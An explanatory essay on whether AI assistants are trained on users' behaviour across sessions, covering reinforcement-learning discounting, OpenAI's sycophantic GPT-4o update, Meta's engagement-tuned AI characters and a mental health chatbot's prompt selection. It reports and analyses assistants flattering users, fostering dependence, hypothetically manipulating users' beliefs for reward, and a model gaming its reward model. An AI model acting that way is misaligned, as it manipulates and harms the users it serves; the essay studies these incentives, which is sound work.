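# Whether AI assistants are trained on how users behave across many sessions

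## What would count as training on feedback from many sessions?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. A company trains it in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous number of documents. Pretraining alone produces a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that continues a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The second phase, post-training, teaches the model to answer people's requests.

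Post-training is also when users' behaviour can shape a model. Companies log thumbs-up clicks, replies and patterns of use, and could in principle train on any of them. Training on how people react to an answer is well documented. It is much less clear whether any developer also trains its assistant on what the same people do days or weeks later, in other conversations. This matters because an assistant rewarded for its users' later behaviour can sometimes get more reward by changing the users.

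### How a score becomes a change in the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of an update that led ChatGPT to flatter people, describes how its models are trained after pretraining. The developer first trains the pretrained model on examples of good responses written by people or other models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and a set of reward signals rates them. The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals are meant to measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses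 people prefer.

Reinforcement learning is older than chatbots, and its vocabulary fits them a little awkwardly. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which the training algorithm adds up reward. In a textbook exercise where a program balances a pole on a moving cart, the episode runs until the pole tips over or the cart leaves its track, and every step before that earns a point. The total is the return:

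G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step and r₁ the reward at the next. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

For a chatbot, this sum often has only one term. In standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one response, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of the response. A session, meaning one continuous conversation or working period between a user and an assistant, may contain thirty responses and so thirty episodes. To reward an assistant for what happens across sessions, a developer would need a single episode that spans several sessions with the same user. In the formula, r₀ would then be the reward from today's session, r₁ the reward from the next one, and γ the weight given to the next session's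 reward relative to today's.

Published values of γ are easy to misread for this reason. RLHF code usually sets γ to 1, but that γ applies across the tokens (words or parts of words) of one response, so that a score at the end counts equally for all of them. It doesn't mean that training gives full weight to what the user does in later sessions. The word "session" can mislead too. *Mosaic* (2026) describes "multi-session" reinforcement learning for a search agent that writes itself a summary whenever its working context fills up, then starts afresh from the summary. These sessions all belong to one task, which is scored once at the end, and no user leaves and returns between them.

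### Four practices that sound alike

A company that says its assistant learns from users over time might mean several things. The most ordinary meaning is that it pools data from many sessions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports training on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The researchers split these into about 50,000 pieces, each consisting of the conversation so far, a response, and the user's next message. The next message serves as feedback on the response, since a user who asks for a shorter version, for example, shows that the response was too long. Although the data comes from thousands of sessions, the feedback on each response comes only from the message right after it.

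A model can also read past sessions as context. Assistants' memory features supply stored notes or old chats alongside a new request, and training can use the same material. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) summarised each WildChat user's history into a short persona. The model wrote 64 candidate responses to each new request, and a reward model scored them using the persona. The researchers then paired the best and worst responses and trained the policy towards the best. A user's long history therefore affects which responses are rewarded, but the score doesn't take into account anything the user does afterwards.

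Cross-session credit rewards or penalises a response for what the same user does in a later session. The clearest working example is a video recommendation system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, described in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023). A session starts when someone opens the app and ends when they leave, and the system's penalty for that session is the time until the person comes back. Training minimises the discounted sum of those gaps, with a discount factor (γ) of 1 between requests within a session and 0.95 from one session to the next. In a live comparison with a common tuning method, the new system increased how often people opened the app by 0.45% after about a hundred days. Kuaishou put it into full use.

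Last, a company can use long-run behaviour to choose between finished models. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users, and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage patterns. These tests are used to choose a version, but they don't give the training algorithm information about which responses made it do better. Many such choices over time might still shift models towards whatever brings people back.

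Training uses cross-session credit if a response's effect on what the user does next week changes the weight update that makes that response more or less likely. Kuaishou's recommender meets this test, but the WildChat studies do not. A/B tests don't meet it either, because the weights are already fixed. A user who returns next week with a new question may supply new training data, but this doesn't count because that data bears on next week's response.

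The question is more reliable than a look at γ or at the official length of an episode. Cai and colleagues also tried γ = 0 in a simulator, which looks like indifference to the future and wasn't. The penalty for a session was already the wait until the next one, so the system still learned to bring people back, just one visit ahead. (The average simulated wait was 2.00 days with γ at 0 and 1.96 with γ at 0.9.)

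Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue for a general version of this point in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Suppose a recommender always picks the item with the highest predicted long-term metric, such as retention, and the company repeatedly deploys it, collects data and retrains the predictor. Retraining evaluates the current policy and redeployment improves on it, as in long-horizon reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, the loop ends at the same policy that a long-horizon reinforcement learner would reach. This equivalence is an idealisation because, as Carroll and colleagues concede, accurate predictions are hard to get and real users keep changing. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. A reward model that predicted from a single response whether the user would still be active in a month would give responses credit for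 effects across sessions, even though each training episode was still only one response long.

Some systems are borderline cases. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) define a formula for retention at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, but don't train on it because return visits are sparse, delayed and hard to attribute. Instead, they train on behaviour within a session that predicts return, such as saving images or following a chain of related ones. Whether a particular user comes back the next week doesn't affect the weight update, so strictly speaking this isn't training on feedback from many sessions. But engineers chose the rewards because they correlate with return visits, and to the extent that the link is causal, the training still encourages users to return. The link looks modest, since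 the screening model distinguished future regular users from others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Training can also reward an action in one session for its effect in a later one, without basing the reward on user behavior. In *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026), training rewards a decision to store a note when the note later helps produce a good response.

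### A candid answer and a flattering one

Suppose a user wants help with an angry letter to her brother. The policy can give a candid answer, telling her that the letter is unfair and showing her how to fix it. Or it can foster dependence by praising her, rewriting the letter, and suggesting that she run every family message past the assistant. Suppose also that the reward for each session combines ratings and usage on a scale from 0 to 1. In this invented example, the candid answer gets 0.70 today and 0.60 at the next session, when she needs less help. The answer that fosters dependence gets 0.65 today, because she half notices the flattery, and 0.80 at the next session.

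| Weight on the next session (γ) | Candid answer | Answer that fosters dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The woman and the two answers are the same in every row. Dependence lowers the second answer's score by 0.05 today and adds 0.20 later. With the later gain multiplied by the discount factor γ, the two answers tie when 0.05 = 0.20γ, so γ = 0.25. Above that value, training pushes the model towards the second answer even though the first one scored better on the day.

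An example with only two sessions understates the effect. Suppose that dependence adds only 0.01 to the reward of every later session. Over one later session, that can't make up for a loss of 0.05. Over an endless run of sessions, the discounted gains add up to 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 0.05 once γ is above about 0.83. At 0.95, the value in Kuaishou's system, they total 0.19. Effects on a user that are too small to notice from one visit to the next can therefore determine which answer training favours.

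This assumes that dependence raises later reward. If dependence lowered it instead, and the second session brought in 0.40, a higher γ would favour candour more strongly. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* uses a similar toy case, in which pressing a button earns a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Training that counts only the current episode favours pressing the button, and any weight above 0.1 on the next episode favours leaving it alone. The essay also warns that training on short episodes may not produce a model whose goals are limited to short episodes. The test question covers only what training rewards, not what a model may end up pursuing.

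### Why later reward gives a reason to change the user

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function, so the same event is worth the same amount whenever it happens. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward function depend on the user's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and the user scores each step according to their θ at the time. The return is then a sum of terms R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ), where θₜ can depend on the AI's earlier actions. A policy can therefore increase its return by changing the user so that they are easier to please, as well as by satisfying the preferences they already have.

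In one of the paper's examples, an assistant is trained on the future satisfaction of Alice, who has asked for help with eating healthily. Soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging does, so the best policy is to soothe her, and she ends up content with habits she once asked the assistant to help her break. In another example, Bob doesn't want conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points when it first shows him some. Seeing them also makes him a believer, and he then gives the system 100 points each time it shows him more. The system's total is zero after two steps and 100 after three, so for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him.

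A theorem generalises this for a deliberately simple world, finite and predictable, in which the user has two possible states, unchanged and changed, and cannot change back. If the average reward per step from the changed user exceeds the best average available from the unchanged user by a fixed margin, then every optimal policy changes the user over a long enough horizon. This is because changing the user loses a limited amount of reward once, while the margin adds up at every later step. Real people have more than two states and can change back, so the theorem shows that the incentive can exist but not how strong it is in any actual product.

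"Changing the user" is also broad. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how the person would have developed if the AI had done nothing, and by that measure a good mathematics tutor influences students. A manipulation incentive is narrower. It exists when changing the user raises expected reward and serving the user better does not explain the increase.

Longer horizons can even remove bad incentives. Clickbait attracts attention now but erodes trust, so a recommender that optimizes only for immediate engagement will choose it, while one that also optimizes for future engagement may not. According to the paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. *RLHS* (2025) applies a similar idea to RLHF by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge the assistant, which produces less misalignment than immediate ratings do. The effect of a longer horizon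 therefore depends heavily on what the later reward measures. Users may return because they have become dependent on the assistant, whereas an informed judgment of the outcome is less likely to reward dependence. Hindsight ratings from real users still have a weakness, because the assistant has already influenced the people giving them.

Optimising only for the next response does not guarantee honesty either, because a model can also game the reward within a session. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, saw manipulation emerge in simulated conversations of one or two turns. Carroll and colleagues classify standard RLHF as a short-horizon method because it optimises only the reward for the next response. Giving a response credit for reward in later sessions also reinforces influence that lowers reward at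 first but recovers it later.

Any of this can happen without the developer intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, and warns that changing the algorithm or training regime can make the learner start acting on it.

Optimists think developers score an assistant's responses only on what happens in the same conversation, so training can't reward an effect on the user's behaviour a week later. If they are right, flattery and similar faults arise because short-term ratings are too easy to game, and better ratings should reduce them.

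Pessimists reply that developers publish little about their reward signals, and that recommender companies have already shown that training on return visits works and is profitable. They add that an incentive to bring users back can arise even if no one codes a discount factor (γ) that applies across sessions. This can happen if a reward model predicts retention, or if managers choose many successive releases based on retention.

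## Did OpenAI train or select ChatGPT on whether users came back?

The most detailed public record of users' behaviour shaping an assistant is about GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two explanations that spring, and late in the year the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported further details from employees. These accounts describe four measures of what users like, which are easy to confuse.

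| Measure | What one data point covers | Reported use at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | One response | Training reward; comparing versions before release |
| Head-to-head choice | Two responses to the same request | Training reward; comparing versions before release |
| Daily or weekly return rate | A person's visits over several days | Comparing versions before release |
| Daily active users | Everyone who uses ChatGPT on a given day | Dashboards and company goals |

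OpenAI used return visits to help choose which finished version of ChatGPT to release. Clicks and head-to-head choices went into the training reward, but none of the accounts describes a reward computed from return visits.

### The rewards covered single responses and pairs

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI explained that for each update, its engineers often test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them in a single model. The April update combined changes to how user feedback was handled, to memory and to the freshness of the data, among others. One of these changes added a new reward signal computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

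OpenAI's early assessment was that the clicks and the other changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial by itself. The clicks probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how a signal can lose its hold without changing at all. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' clicks favour the flattering answer by 0.9 to 0.5. Let w be the weight on the clicks:

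total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × click score

When w is 0, the candid answer scores higher. At w = 1/3 both answers score 0.7, and above that training favours the flattering answer, even though the primary signal still ranks the two correctly. A thumbs-up adds the same amount to the sum whether or not the user ever comes back.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the employees who analyzed the update reached a similar conclusion, that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI staff.

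OpenAI had been training on users' preferences well before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that an internal shift towards feedback from users, rather than professional evaluators, had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) is a repost of a longer version of the article, which gives the method's internal name as LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". The method used data from head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. In each comparison, the user picked one of two responses.

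The people who described LUPO to the Journal gave no formula. The standard way to train on such choices is to fit a reward model that gives each response a score r, so that

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that users will pick A about 73% of the time. One person who worked on the model described something close to this to the Journal: a language model learns to have the same preferences as the users, and then the training algorithm can "max out the score". Whatever OpenAI meant by "local", each comparison concerns one point in one conversation, and the user chooses before anyone can know what the answer will do to their habits.

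Prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily in this way improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one. Engineers therefore kept relying on the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

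One person who had worked on the model told the Journal that daily active users also rose, and that the increase was a "wow" bump, not just a small, statistically significant one. The claim comes from a single unnamed source and includes no figure, and GPT-4o's new abilities with sound and images might also have drawn people in. But if the account is right, OpenAI got people to use ChatGPT on more days by rewarding answers they liked when they read them. So a jump in return visits after an update is poor evidence that anyone trained on return visits.

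### Return visits helped decide the release

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at a company that had judged its work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

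For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They chose the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI had already finished training HH when it learned this, and the test could not show why people came back. They might have returned because HH was more capable, remembered more about them, or praised them. A study that OpenAI had run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave some reason to worry about the praise. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more,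 so the study doesn't establish that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, but it suggests that frequent visits are a doubtful sign of benefit.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which specialists talk to a model and judge its manner. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off to the team. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

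The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up an internal Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but if the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than its post-mortem suggests.

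OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's managers therefore had to weigh good test scores and a successful A/B test against the impressions of a few specialists. OpenAI said it released HH because of the positive signals from users who had tried it.

It is uncertain how much the return rate contributed to that decision. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't single out usage patterns as the reason for the launch, and the Times account gives no figure for how much more often HH's users came back. Since users also preferred HH's answers, OpenAI might have launched it even without data on return visits.

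### Four days from release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Complaints came right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

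This gives some reason for optimism, because users noticed the flattery that the reward produced, and OpenAI reversed the change in less than a week. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future releases over qualitative warnings even when the A/B results look good.

However, the rollback was quick in large part because the flattery was so obvious. The version that OpenAI restored, called GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering and annoying, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have sacrificed gains in mathematics, science and coding. It did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. The milder sycophancy therefore lasted months longer, which is a reason to doubt that public complaints would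 catch a slow effect on users.

Pessimists put more weight on what happened before the release. The people OpenAI employed to judge how its models behave objected, and OpenAI went with the metrics instead.

### Did OpenAI turn the signals up again?

OpenAI published its first response to the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, days before the fuller post-mortem. In it, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

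That plan could mean asking people weeks later whether the advice they got had served them well, which would give flattery less of an advantage. It could also mean treating continued use as a sign of satisfaction. If OpenAI then scored individual responses by continued use, it would be giving cross-session credit. OpenAI didn't mention the plan again in its post-mortem later that week.

Pressure to bring people back grew over the following months. OpenAI had declared a "code orange", an internal alert, over sycophancy in the spring, and in October Turley declared another over growth. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Platformer also reported the goal, and noted that ChatGPT's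 usage had been flat since the summer while Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

A target for daily users gives managers a reason to prefer whichever version of ChatGPT people return to. But staff can also pursue the target with a faster app, new features or advertising, and the training algorithm doesn't use it as a reward signal.

The next memo dealt with training more directly. On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirms the date. Side projects such as the Sora video generator were to pause for eight weeks. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They also reported that he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects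 of the approach and could now benefit from it.

Seven months after the rollback, Altman wanted to get more out of the kind of data that had helped cause the problem that led to it. This is the pessimists' strongest evidence in the case, but it concerns how hard OpenAI optimizes for user signals, not how long a period those signals cover. In the text that Low reposted, Altman's example of success was reaching the top of LM Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers and nobody records whether they return. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and safety systems.

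Christina Kim, a research lead in post-training at OpenAI, described this work publicly the next day. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *Shaping Model Behavior in GPT-5.1* (2025), she said her team's agenda included "user signals research", by which she meant training reward models on data from people's real use of ChatGPT and using them during reinforcement learning. She said the aim was to work out what a user wants and how the model should best respond, given the rest of the conversation and the information it has about the user's history.

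Kim's remarks confirm that reward models draw on data from live use, at least in research. She described using the user's past to help judge the current response, which is different from scoring that response by what the user does later. But she didn't say which user behaviour the reward models learn to predict, so her remarks don't rule out a reward model that predicts whether users come back.

ChatGPT's later growth doesn't help settle this. In February 2026 Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. It had missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI also released new models that winter, so neither figure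 isolates the effect of user signals.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about its 2026 models

OpenAI has kept telling customers that their feedback shapes its models. As the company prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had taken users' fondness for that model's warmth into account in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI wrote in its *Model release notes* that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow.

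Statements like these don't show whether the feedback entered the reward. Staff may just have read complaints and fixed the problems they found. On the podcast, a product manager described doing this after users called GPT-5 cold. One cause was that the model carried forward too little of what users had said earlier, so a user's mention of a bad day could be lost after ten turns. Another was that ChatGPT switched automatically between models with different styles, so a user who shared a cancer diagnosis could suddenly get a clinical reply. Problems like these can be fixed without a new reward.

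Developers can also use feedback from users to test models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model in May, reports that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Four weeks later, OpenAI released a revised version, and a research lead listed sycophancy among the areas of improvement, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy a year earlier.

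The most detailed account of OpenAI's recent rewards is *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. It traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Investigators compared different outputs for the same task and found that in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, this reward tended to score outputs with the creature words higher. The reward therefore scored single outputs and did not involve return visits. But the investigators were looking for the cause of a verbal habit, so the lack of any mention of return visits is weak evidence about OpenAI's other rewards.

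The goblins also make it harder to separate training from release. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but the habit spread to responses given when it was off, partly because developers reused the model's outputs as examples in later training. A way of speaking that helps one version win an A/B test could pass to later versions in the same way, even if no reward is based on whether users return.

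## Can choosing models by return visits replace training on them?

OpenAI's release of HH was a single choice between finished models. Meta has documented a long series of such choices for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of the language model behind these characters, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight released between August 2024 and March 2025. Meta's stated goal was engagement, so this is a social product rather than a general assistant like ChatGPT. The paper still shows in detail what a company can do with return visits while keeping them out of the reward.

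Meta measured return visits in A/B tests of finished versions of these models, and used the results to judge each version and decide how to train the next. During training, no reply earned a higher reward because the user came back the next day. If using A/B tests this way works nearly as well as rewarding return visits directly, it matters much less that each training episode is only one reply long.

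### From logged chats to the next version

A cycle starts with users' chats with the current version. Meta filters them for privacy and safety and removes near-duplicates. At least 10% of the remaining sample must be conversation openings, since first impressions matter, and no single character may supply more than 3% of it.

Annotators then read a character's description and the conversation so far, and rank two possible replies by how engaging they are. They also rewrite poor replies and flag needless refusals and stock phrases. Meta fits reward models to the rankings, using the standard formula for choices between pairs.

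Meta first tunes the model with rejection sampling. For each logged request, it generates a batch of replies and trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring one if its score clears a threshold. A short round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, then fixes urgent problems with safety and style. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes only the next reply to a fixed conversation history and the reward model scores that reply. Meta chose this set-up to avoid simulating the rest of the conversation.

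Candidates then go through offline checks, including the win rate, which is how often a reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the old version's. A seven-day A/B test on real users follows, usually with 10% of the traffic in each group.

### Breadth counts the days on which people engage

Meta judges the A/B tests by two numbers, engagement breadth and engagement depth. For breadth, let Y be 1 if user i engaged in period d and 0 if not. Each user's score is the average over the set of periods D, and breadth is the average score of everyone in the group:

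Ȳᵢ = (1/|D|) × Σ Yᵢ,d

breadth = average of Ȳᵢ over all users in the group

An appendix describes Ȳᵢ as the user's average daily participation, so the periods are days. Someone who chats on three days in a week scores 3/7, however many messages they send. Breadth therefore measures return visits, although Meta doesn't describe it that way.

Depth is the average engagement over the week, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at all. It doesn't distinguish long sittings from frequent visits, because forty messages in one evening count the same as eight on each of five days. It can also fall harmlessly when a new version attracts casual users who send one message each, because they lower the average even if everyone else's use stays the same.

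Meta reports each result as a lift, the percentage by which the test group's figure exceeds the control group's. If people in the control group engaged on an average of two days a week, a breadth lift of 8.8% would mean that people in the test group averaged about 2.18 days.

| Version | Release | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Reward-model win rate on users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | Aug 2024 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
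| V9 | Sep 2024 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | Sep 2024 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | Oct 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| V12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| V13 | Jan 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| V14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| V15 | Mar 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Six of the eight releases improved on both breadth and depth. V8 did not improve on breadth, and V12 did not improve on depth. Nie and colleagues report positive lifts for seven of the eight, which is true of each measure separately. The largest lifts, 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth, came from different versions. Five of the eight breadth lifts have confidence intervals that exclude zero.

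The eight breadth lifts compound to about 21%, assuming that Meta compared each version with the one before it and that the gains lasted beyond the test week. Some of the improvement came from changes unrelated to how the characters talked. Letting users ask for pictures in V9 raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as that version's total lift.

### The version that pleased the reward model

V12 had the highest win rate on prompts from real users, at 70.7%. On prompts from Meta's internal testing, the reward model scored its replies higher only 43.7% of the time. The people who used V12 sent fewer messages than the control group and came back no more often. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had led V12 to write replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

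Their results don't fit that limit very well, since V14 and V11 both exceeded it and had the two largest breadth lifts. The gap between the two sets of prompts distinguishes V12 more clearly than the win rate alone, because V14 and V11 also did well on the internal prompts.

The reward model gave V12 excellent scores, and only an A/B test on real users showed that they didn't prefer it. A company that selects models by return visits can therefore catch reward model errors that the scores alone don't reveal, but this selection also keeps the whole process aimed at return visits.

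### Why Meta kept users' reactions out of reinforcement learning

As a more direct option, Meta trained models to predict how a user would react to a reply, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up or a "love" emoji, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found that these predictors were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

Users usually saved their thumbs-up for the final answer and rarely gave one to a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions. They also tended to click at the end of a chat, around the time of thank-yous and good-nights, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. The researchers compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Positive reactions were also more common in some kinds of chat than in others, so a predictor could do well by recognising the kind of chat, such as romantic role-play.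 The predictor also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had been before the reply.

Meta kept two of the predictors, for thumbs-ups and for continued conversation, to help choose examples in rejection sampling. The model learns to imitate the chosen replies, so user signals still affect its weights. The effect is weaker, though, because each example is a reply that an existing model already produces. Neither signal measures what users do in later sessions.

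In another project, Meta was more willing to use such a signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes using predicted love reactions as a primary reward, partly because they correlate with long-term retention. It also warns that the predictor mainly captures positive tone, so it needs to be combined with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### The tests also choose how Meta trains

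Meta A/B tests promising changes to its training recipe as well as new versions of the model. One test compared two reinforcement learning methods that started from the same model and data. Online DPO learns from pairs of replies the model generates during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's score with the others. GRPO raised breadth by 1.52% more than online DPO did, and Meta switched to it.

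In a second test, using conversation histories from the latest version's chats as prompts gave 1.6% more breadth and 10.6% more depth than using histories from older versions. Feedback from live use also led Meta to revise the questions it asked annotators.

Choices like these last longer than the choice of a release, because they affect every update in every later training run. GRPO does not inherently favour flattery, and a lab could use it to train a model on mathematics. But when the reward is a prediction of which reply people will find engaging, a lab that chooses the method that brings people back most often is choosing a better way to maximise that reward.

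### How much can picking a winner achieve?

Suppose a company has eight candidate models and no idea in advance which is best. Choosing one by return visits can pass at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information from users to the model, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers, and a noisy test passes on less. Eight such choices would supply at most 24 bits, which is too little to teach a model which sentence to say to which user. By comparison, a training run of 2,000 updates with 500 scored replies in each would use a million scores, and each update can adjust billions of weights.

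It can still move a single trait a long way. Suppose the candidates' true effects on return visits follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of eight is then 1.42σ above the mean. Extra candidates help slowly, with the best of 100 at about 2.5σ and the best of 1,000 at about 3.2σ. If the test has a standard error of s, the expected gain from picking the apparent best of eight falls to

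gain = 1.42 × σ² / √(σ² + s²)

Selection also changes traits that nobody is measuring. If flattery has a correlation of ρ with return visits among the candidates, picking the one of eight that truly gets the most return visits raises flattery by 1.42ρ standard deviations. With ρ = 0.3, that is 0.43 standard deviations per round. Over eight rounds it adds up to 3.4, provided that each new set of candidates is on average as flattering as the previous winner and varies as much as the previous set.

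The size of a standard deviation depends on how different training makes the candidates. If all eight flatter users about equally, choosing among them has little effect on flattery. With HH, training had already produced an unusually flattering candidate, so a single choice was enough to release it to all users.

### Eight rounds of selection on a mental health chatbot

Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, provides real values for these quantities. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) report eight rounds in which Slingshot chose Ash's system prompt by how many users returned the next day, without changing the model's weights. In each round, AI agents studied recent conversations and wrote new prompts, which clinical experts reviewed. An A/B test of about 48 hours then compared one to three of the new prompts with the current one.

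Seven of the eight rounds produced a winner. Chaining the measured gains gives a 29.4% rise in next-day returns, but this is too high because the winner of a noisy comparison usually owes part of its measured gain to chance. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate a rise of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Slingshot kept no group of users on the original prompt, so the total had to be estimated by combining short comparisons.

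The candidates' true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88%, while the measurements of those effects had an average standard error of 3.05%. Given those values, choosing among eight candidates with a perfect test would gain 2.7% over the average candidate. A test as noisy as Slingshot's would gain 1.4% with eight candidates and 0.8% with three. The average candidate was about 1% better than the prompt it challenged, presumably because the agents had written it to fix faults they found in real conversations. Writing the candidates well therefore mattered at least as much as choosing between them.

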